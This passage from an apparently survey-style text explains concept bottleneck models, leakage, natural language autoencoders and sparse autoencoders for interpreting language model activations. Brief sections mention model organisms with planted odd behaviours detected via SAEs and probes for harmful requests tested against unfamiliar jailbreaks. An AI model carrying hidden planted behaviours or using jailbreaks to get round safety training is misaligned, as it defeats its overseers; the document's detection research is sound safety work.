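| Lead of the best unit over the second best | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The rank correlation is close to what the loss rewards, so its rise mainly confirms that training worked. Di Folco and colleagues attribute the apparent failure of separation in the last row to the data, because the volumes are correlated with each other. Using labels to tie each unit to a property does not remove such correlations. If two volumes had a correlation of 0.95, a unit that matched one perfectly would explain all of its variance and 90% of the other's, so its lead could be no more than 0.10.

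### Predicting the concepts first

In a concept bottleneck model, the latent units have names before training starts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older design for modern networks. One stage, $f$, predicts a list of concepts from the input, and another, $h$, computes the answer from those predictions alone:

$$\hat c=f(x),\qquad \hat y=h(\hat c)$$

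"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested its method on two tasks. The first was grading the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. The second was identifying 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour.

There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, $h$ learns from the true concepts and never sees the predictions of $f$ until the model is in use. In sequential training, $f$ learns the concepts first, and $h$ then learns from its predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

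$$L_Y(\hat y,y)+\lambda\sum_j L_C(\hat c_j,c_j)$$

where $L_Y$ is the error in the answer, $L_C$ the error in a concept and $\lambda$ the weight given to the concepts.

The bottleneck did little harm to accuracy. For the X-rays, graded for severity from 0 to 3, the joint model's root mean square error was 0.42 and an ordinary network's was 0.44. For birds, the joint model was wrong 20% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%. The X-rays are a favourable case, since radiologists use those same ten concepts to decide the grade.

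A person can also correct the model while it is in use. If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite that concept's value, and $h$ recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones, and correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Correction also helped with the birds, but that result is optimistic because the simulation assumes that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species share the same concepts.

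Independent training gave the lowest error when all the concepts were corrected, because its $h$ had been trained on true values. Without correction, it did slightly worse than the other methods. In a joint model with $\lambda$ reduced to 0.01, replacing the predicted X-ray concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. The second stage had evidently learned to rely on something in the predicted values other than the concepts.

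### What a score can carry besides its concept

This extra content is called leakage, and it is easy to construct by hand. Leave out the squares in the middle position, so that half of the rest stand on the left and half on the right. The only concept is "large", which is true for sides of 8 or more, and the task is to say which side the square is on. Size says nothing about that. But suppose that the first stage gives these scores:

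| Score for "large" | Square on the left | Square on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Large square | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Small square | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 always gives the correct size. But the side can also be computed from the score by $h$, since it depends on whether the score lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The score therefore carries one full bit of information about the side, even though the true concept carries none.

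Joint training favors such scores when they lower the total loss. If the concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, these scores add 0.11 to it on average, whereas completely confident correct scores would add nothing. Knowing the side lowers the task loss by 0.69, so these scores reduce the total loss until $\lambda$ exceeds about 6.5. Scores of 0.99 and 0.97 for large squares, and 0.01 and 0.03 for small ones, would carry the same bit with a fifth of the concept loss.

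If a person corrects the model by replacing its value of 0.85 for a large square on the right with the true value, 1, the second stage gives the answer for a square on the left, which is wrong.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training joint models for the knee X-rays with only one concept each. They compared each model with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. Across concepts, the predictor's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, and the joint models' error from 0.44 to 0.50. This gap suggests leakage, because a model that used only its prediction of one concept should not do so much better than a predictor given the true value. With all ten concepts, the predictor given the true values had the lower error, at 0.16 compared with 0.42 for the joint model.

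Margeloiu and colleagues thought that the other two training methods avoided the problem, because their errors were similar to those of the predictor with the true concept. But the errors they reported for sequential training were slightly lower than that predictor's for nine of the ten concepts. They also applied saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a unit, to the bird models. In these maps, the unit for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the unit for leg colour did not depend on the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues admit that saliency maps may be unsuited to this purpose, so the X-ray experiment is stronger evidence.

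Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. They then froze this network and trained another to predict from its two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The true concept labels would allow only guessing, at 50% accuracy, but the scores gave 69%. The "is a 4" score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between 4s and other digits, so it also carries some information about which other digit the image shows.

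An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers and labeled each case by whether at least two of them were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. They measured performance as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half. A model using the true values of the two concepts would score 0.875. Half of the positive cases have both concepts and rank above every negative case. The other half have one concept, so they rank above the negative cases with none and tie with those that have one, for an average of 0.75. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two concept units must have carried information about the third number.

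Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not prevent leakage, because the unit did not reliably learn that concept. Removing correlations between the units also failed, because uncorrelated units can still depend on each other. Leakage undermines conclusions drawn from the concept scores as well as corrections to them. For example, a model that predicts Parkinson's disease well from a tremor score does not show that tremors predict the disease, because the score may carry other information.

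### Measuring and reducing leakage

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second stage would work in the example of the squares, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores carry information only about their concepts. Rounding limits each concept to one bit, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc information bottleneck. The loss in an ordinary concept bottleneck model requires each unit to contain its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of rounded concepts with random, meaningless definitions captured a good deal about the images. A hundred yes-or-no answers can together identify an input even if each carries little information.

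Two papers from 2025 try to measure leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* trains one linear classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, and counts it as leakage when the second does better. In its example, a model predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, by Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, directly estimates the extra information in the predicted concepts. Its tests used mostly synthetic data, and the stability of the estimate depended on the classifier used to compute it.

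*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two such measures to four designs. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the true concept does. For the squares, it is one bit. Interconcept leakage is the same kind of excess, measured between two concepts. The ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for concept-task leakage and 0.012 for interconcept leakage. Two variants that represent concepts more richly leaked roughly twice as much about the label, and a fourth design scored almost zero on both measures.

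That fourth design got its score by predicting the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A leakage measure cannot detect information that bypasses the concepts. Designers sometimes add such bypasses to keep accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts them as a form of leakage. The scores also come from a single seed, so the smaller differences between designs may not hold with other seeds.

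### Ten units for ten digits

Labels can shape a latent space without appearing in the loss. Gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. One of its developers used it to train a VAE on handwritten digits, with ten latent units, one for each digit.

When the network receives an image of a 7, the encoder computes all ten values and the decoder redraws the image from them. Ordinary training would adjust the encoder through all ten units, but the developer detached nine of them, so the training algorithm treated their values as constants and only the unit for 7 passed the error back to the encoder. The loss was the usual VAE loss, which doesn't require a higher value to mean more of a digit. In some runs a unit represented its digit by a negative value, so the developer added a ReLU to prevent negative values.

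After training, picking the unit with the largest value identified the digit 92.58% of the time. In an online demonstration, visitors can move a slider for each unit and see the decoder produce different digits. The reconstructions were not very good, and the developer had to train the model a few times to get one that worked well enough for the demonstration.

A commenter objected that the developer had imposed an interpretation and then found it again. The developer had known that the data contained ten digits, used the labels to decide where to detach the units, and then found ten digit units. The commenter thought this was much like training ten autoencoders on one digit each and joining them together. The developer replied that no label enters the loss, so it was not obvious beforehand that the units would specialise in this way. The developer added that the encoder shares computation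 between digits, and that ten separate autoencoders would offer no direct way to classify an image from its latent values. The commenter accepted that they had probably misunderstood the method, and the developer agreed that the model had no practical use.

The commenter was right that the meaning came from the labels. Although they do not appear in the loss, they determine every update to the encoder. If the developer had sorted the same images into ten groups by slant, the units would presumably have come to represent slant. The result is therefore not evidence that a network trained without labels would divide handwriting into ten digits.

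Training did not guarantee this result, though. The unit for 7 could have responded just as strongly to 1s, because it received its training signal only from 7s and no term in the loss compared it with the other units or required it to stay low for a 1. The developer guesses that the ordinary VAE penalty was enough to keep the digits apart. The 92.58% shows that this way of imposing labels works, at least in the chosen run, but not that each unit holds only the identity of its digit. The same ten numbers must also convey how thick, slanted or rounded the digit is.

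### Named concepts in language models

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with 8.4 billion parameters, uses the same design. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes its bottleneck as containing 33,732 supervised medical concepts. A user can overwrite the value of any concept, as the radiologist does. Overall, the paper concludes that interpretability methods could not correct language models' errors, even where the internal representations were nearly perfect.

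*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a model that combines supervised concepts with others that it discovers during training. Each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and adding that direction steers the text towards the concept. In ordinary models, researchers have to estimate such a direction after training, whereas here it is one of the parameters the model uses to compute its output. The direction therefore has a causal role, but this doesn't establish that its name describes that role. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) extends steering from one concept at a time to combinations that did not occur in training, and reports that these combinations reveal a flaw in how users set the concept values.

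A list of concepts can also serve as an added bottleneck. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), an encoder compresses a language model's activations into a few active concepts. A decoder receives only these concepts and a question, and predicts how the model will behave. This is the same arrangement as SciNet's, with a language model in place of the pendulum. The decoder did better than one without the sparse bottleneck. Anyone can check its answers because they concern the model's behaviour. However, Rudin's objection about COMPAS applies here too.

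### A text as the bottleneck

The most readable bottleneck would be plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at the AI company Anthropic. One language model, the verbaliser, receives the activations of a single layer at a single token (a word or part of a word) and writes a short description. Another, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to recover the activations. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

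$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert a-\bar a\rVert^2}$$

where $a$ stands for the activations, $\hat a$ for the reconstruction and $\bar a$ for the average activations. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For three of Anthropic's Claude models the score reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be in English. Both models therefore first train on Claude-generated summaries, which are guesses about what a language model might represent internally as it processes a passage. A further penalty keeps the verbaliser's output close to the style of these summaries.

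Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French to test whether the two models had developed a private code. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to use mostly the text's ordinary meaning. They also compared claims in the descriptions with the passage the model was reading. Many of the claims were false, more often about details than about themes. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim.

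Their strongest test was to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude choose odd numbers more often, though the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

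Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such edits show a causal connection, but not that they show the description of the state is correct. The difference between the two reconstructions carries the content of the edit, so Claude may react as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. Their main objection concerns the training goal. A good reconstruction establishes sufficiency, as defined earlier, because it proves that the text contains enough information to identify the activations, but a false sentence can also contain that information.

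A text autoencoder can score highly on reconstruction even when its descriptions are almost entirely wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, started from deliberately false descriptions written by Claude. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. An autoencoder that started from sincere descriptions explained 70%, but its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training on reconstruction. One explanation is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, and a version trained only on the closing paragraph about that token reached 67%. The model and the training data were small, and Anthropic's descriptions were much more accurate, with 64% of claims about themes holding up.

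Even a true description of a model's activations may add nothing to what the input text already shows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks used to evaluate such methods, a verbaliser could answer from the original input without the activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore looked for information that a model encodes but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essayist. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it answered better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This is evidence that the descriptions can reveal information the model does not otherwise state, though a stronger model could infer much of it from the text alone.

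Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more useful. Scores on all the tests improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind mathematical answers. They then added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, which made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they applied it throughout training, the verbaliser's descriptions became vague and evasive, so they used it only in the last 50 steps. The reward also covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, which excludes claims about the model's own reasoning.

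## Sparse latent layers trained on another network's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a language model's activations in numbers, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes them in sentences, which can be false and still help the reconstruction. An SAE usually has many more latent units than the layer it describes, but only a few are active for any one input. Researchers hope each unit will stand for one recognisable thing.

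### More features than dimensions

The units of an ordinary network are hard to interpret partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. In this literature, a feature is a property that the network represents as a direction in the space of its activations. The hypothesis is that a layer with $n$ units can hold $m$ features even if $m$ is much larger than $n$:

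$$a=\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j\,f_j$$

Here $a$ is the layer's activations, $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $s_j$ is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given input.

For example, a layer with two units could represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit's activation is 1 when the first feature is present and −0.5 when either of the others is, so no single label fits that unit. Three latent units can separate the features if each takes the dot product of the two activations with one feature's direction. The result is 1 for the feature that is present and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative results to zero.

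Superposition works only if the features seldom occur together. If two are present at once, both readings drop to 0.5. If all three are present, their directions cancel out, and the activations are the same as when none is. An SAE's latent layer is therefore wide, to give every feature a unit, and sparsely active, because few features are present at a time.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In an SAE, the latent values $z$ and the reconstructed activations $\hat a$ are

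$$z=\varsigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent unit adds to the reconstruction, and training should make these columns match the true directions $f_j$. The original loss is

$$L=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$$

The second term is the L1 penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the value of each active unit. Training keeps the decoder's columns at length 1, because otherwise halving every latent value and doubling every column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

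The penalty also distorts the values it leaves active. If one unit's direction matches a feature of strength $s$ exactly, the loss is $(s-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z=s-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, a feature of strength 1 gets the value 0.8, and the unit ignores any feature weaker than 0.2. Later designs control sparsity in other ways:

- TopK keeps the $k$ largest latent values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
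- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, $k$ per input on average, so some inputs can use more units than others.
- JumpReLU gives each unit a threshold that it learns in training. Values below the threshold become zero and larger ones stay as they are.
- Matryoshka SAEs contain nested groups of units, and each group has to reconstruct the activations without the units outside it. This encourages the smallest group to hold general features and the rest to add detail.

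The Matryoshka design is partly a response to feature absorption. An SAE may have one unit for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general unit may then stay off for "lion", because the specific unit already accounts for it.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. The layer has 2,304 activations, and each SAE had 73,728 latent units, of which about 160 were active at a time in the main comparison. There are so many ways to choose 160 of 73,728 units that the choice alone could carry about 1,640 bits. Sparsity therefore restricts the form of the description much more than the amount of information in it.

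A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct a language model's activations. The language model runs without the SAE, so a label on one of the SAE's latent units describes the language model only if the unit's direction affects that model's computation.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

An SAE is trained on activations alone, without the list of concepts that a concept bottleneck model needs in advance. To interpret a unit, researchers look for what the passages that activate it most have in common. Korznikov and colleagues write that early SAEs, trained on small language models, contained units for DNA sequences and legal terms. Developers then applied the method to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

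Paulo and Belrose (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that many researchers hoped to use sparse autoencoders to list every feature in a model, which might make it possible to check, for instance, that the model will never lie. That would require a single correct list of features and a method that finds it.

SAEs also have more modest uses. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mention studies in which SAEs helped remove bias from classifiers and find undesirable features in a model of human preferences. They note that each study examines one example in detail and that the comparisons with other methods vary in rigour. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains an SAE on representations of words in context, combined with the probabilities language models assign to those words, to find specific kinds of text on which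 one model does better than another.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses Google's pre-trained SAEs to look for odd behaviours planted in small test models. It ranks the latent units by how active they are, and by how much their activity differs from that in the original model. A judge who already knows the planted behaviour then decides how many of the top 150 units are relevant. The procedure therefore tests whether evidence of a known behaviour is present, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

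### Testing recovery on known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding up about 20 of them, with varying strengths. Each SAE had 3,200 latent units and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. For every true direction, they then looked for the most similar decoder column, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

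In one version, where all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about two thirds of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with a similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active units leaves less room for alternative solutions.

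In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from one example in 16 to one in about 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones.

Differences in how often features occur explain much of this gap. Korznikov and colleagues spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarer half for less than 1%. Leaving out the rarer half would hardly increase an SAE's loss. But 71% is more than 55%, so the three weaker designs must also have reconstructed some of the remaining activations with directions that matched no true feature.

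This test assumes superposition, so it evaluates SAEs under their own assumptions. Its features are also independent, which real features are not. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated it on another artificial data set, this one with correlated features. TopK again did best, with an average similarity of 0.64 between true features and their closest matches when 20 units were active. The other three scored between 0.31 and 0.44 while explaining 77–84% of the variance.

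### Random directions that score well

For real activations, researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues asked how high these scores would be if an important part of the SAE were random. They built three such baselines:

- a fixed decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder trains as usual
- a nearly fixed decoder, whose directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values
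- a fixed encoder, whose weights stay random while the decoder and the activation thresholds are trained

They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on reconstruction and three other scores. The interpretability score is a forward simulation test that uses language models instead of people. One model reads passages that activate a latent unit and describes the unit, and another uses that description to predict whether the unit activates on other passages. Sparse probing finds the single latent unit that best separates examples with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that unit classifies new examples.

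Causal editing tests whether changing latent values alters one fact and leaves others alone. For example, researchers copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues give an interpretability score of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the trained SAE. The nearly fixed decoder scored 0.88, but with the fixed encoder only about 30% of the units scored above 0.7. Some units in the baselines had descriptions as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The other results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active units were:

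| Score | Trained SAE | Fixed decoder | Nearly fixed decoder | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by comparing the trained SAE with the best baseline for each score (0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing). The two baseline figures come from different designs, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across two language models and several layers and designs, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, with three seeds for each, though training made only a small difference to these two scores.

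The causal editing score also has a high baseline. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would fail to change the intended fact but leave all the others intact. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, so the score could hardly have distinguished them from random directions there.

Units in the nearly fixed decoder can still turn a long way from their random starting directions towards real features. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting value. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 lowers this limit to 0.31. With that setting, causal editing still scored 0.68 and sparse probing 0.64, so the freedom to turn does not explain most of the result. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the encoder learns to pick useful combinations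 from a very large set of random directions. With tens of thousands of units, some will also correlate with any given concept by chance.

SAEs with largely random parts score nearly as high as fully trained ones, so a high score does not show that an SAE has learned the network's features. This does not mean that trained SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train the same three baselines and report the gap on each score. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) similarly points out that, for image SAEs, measures such as reconstruction error do not directly test whether the units match meaningful concepts.

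### Which features return under another seed

If a network has one true set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. Because the order of the units is arbitrary, they matched the units one-to-one across each pair to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

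Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small language model, had about 32,000 latent units each and shared 42% of their features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 units each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Larger SAEs shared a smaller percentage of their features, and longer training increased the percentage. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more than TopK SAEs.

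The features that only one of the two SAEs learned were often easy to interpret. One unit, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had no close counterpart. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features that the model uses.

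Even 30% is far more than chance would produce, since two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined how the features that recur differ from those that don't. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and counted how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. About 52% of the features had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%.

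Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable features and groups of unstable ones four times as large, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more. Descriptions of unstable features often concerned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while those of stable features more often covered phrases and broader meanings.

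Although individual unstable features seldom returned, together they occupied nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. This resembles the rotation of two independent factors, where the plane stays the same but its axes can point in any direction. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial features. When 20 features lay in a shared plane, a typical SAE unit in that plane returned in only about a quarter of the runs, whereas features with their own directions returned nearly every time. They note that this explanation may not cover every unstable feature in a real model.

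How stable an SAE is depends on its design, and stability can come at the expense of reconstruction. These are some of their results for GPT-2:

| Design | Average active units | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |

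More training reduces the share of unstable features, but in the TopK setting that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled the features from several runs, used the ones that recurred most often to initialise a new SAE, and trained it briefly. The new SAE was much more stable and reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one, but this method requires training several SAEs first.

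They also ran a control with a randomly initialized GPT-2. SAEs trained on its activations can get good interpretability scores, but few of their features reappeared with other seeds. Checking for recurrence therefore reveals a failure that descriptions alone can miss. However, the language model may not use a recurring feature, since any regular pattern in the activations could reappear every time.

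The amount of training data affects recurrence much more than reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction came close to the reference with a small fraction of the data. But for one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference with 5 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features converge as the data grow, but only under several assumptions, including identifiability, which here means that all best solutions of the training problem contain the same features, though possibly in a different order.

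Small SAEs can be much more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used one with 15 latent units to sort a language model's sentences into types. On average, 93.3% of its features matched across five seeds. An SAE this small can provide reliable broad categories, but it cannot list a model's features. For larger SAEs, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting feature stability across seeds along with the reconstruction loss.

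### Comparisons with simpler methods

Practical tasks are another test of SAEs. If latent units match the concepts in a language model, they should help to detect whether an input has some property. The usual method is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage when labelled data were scarce or faulty, because a probe that uses a few meaningful units should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw activations.

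The study used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, it trained a classifier on the latent units whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. The competing methods, which included linear probes and small neural networks, used the original activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. They measured the chosen method's performance on the new data with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Including them brought no meaningful improvement when there were few examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison,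 SAE probes also did no better than ordinary probes when some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the new data differed from the training data, for example because the text was in another language.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about this work, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline. SAEs helped find mislabelled examples and accidental patterns in the data, but simpler methods could also find these. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

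In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team announced that it would give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They had trained probes to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on new data that included unfamiliar jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

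A linear probe on the original activations was almost perfect, even on the new data. A single latent unit could not separate even the training examples. About 20 units together could, but they did clearly worse on the new data. Adapting the SAE to chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On the new data, this probe too did worse than the one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the information that distinguishes harmful requests. They could not tell whether the language model has no single feature for harmful intent or whether the SAE failed to find it. A linear probe can succeed in either case, because it can combine many features.

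Smith and colleagues had also used SAEs to find that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. They corrected this before the comparison, since the linear probe might otherwise have learned the misleading pattern. They still consider SAEs useful for investigating unexplained behaviour and praise Matryoshka SAEs for reducing feature absorption. But they no longer expect SAEs to transform interpretability, and suspect that the field has invested too much in them.

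### Replies from researchers who use SAEs

In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models towards chosen concepts, even simple baselines did better than SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They argue that the benchmark did not fully show what SAEs can do, and that choosing and labelling the latent units with a supervised procedure brings SAE steering close to the performance of LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights. The directions may therefore have been better than the earlier labels suggested. But this procedure requires labelled data, and one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they did not need it.

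Other researchers hope to improve the SAEs themselves, but progress is hard to measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the scores in the standard benchmark. Two failed, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

A different reply is that the critics tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Peng and colleagues make this argument in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. When researchers can already name a property and label examples of it, a linear probe takes less compute and usually works better. An SAE can suggest properties that nobody has thought to label, as *BehaviorBox* does with the texts on which two models differ.

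For this purpose, it matters less that another seed would produce different features. Suppose a latent unit leads researchers to suspect that a model does badly on legal citations. They can collect new citations and measure the model's errors on them without using the SAE again, so the result doesn't depend on whether the unit reappears in another run. However, they cannot conclude that the model has no other weaknesses just because none appeared in one SAE.

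## How feature-correlation maps are made and read

A feature-correlation map is a table with a row for each latent unit and a column for each known property. Each cell gives the strength of their association. Researchers can compare every unit with every property this way when an autoencoder or VAE has only a few latent units. A sparse autoencoder has so many units that researchers usually label each one from the passages that activate it most.

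### Making a map

The procedure has five steps:

1. Encode inputs that the network did not train on, so that the map does not depend on memorised examples.
2. Record the latent values of each input alongside its known properties.
3. Calculate an association, such as a Pearson correlation, for every pair of a unit and a property.
4. Reorder the rows so that the strongest associations lie near the diagonal.
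5. Colour each cell according to its value.

Suppose that an autoencoder for the images of squares has three latent units. Unit 1 increases as the square moves right, unit 2 decreases as the square grows, and unit 3 holds only noise. Over the 85 images, the Pearson correlations are:

| | Size | Position | Right-hand edge | White area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.99 |
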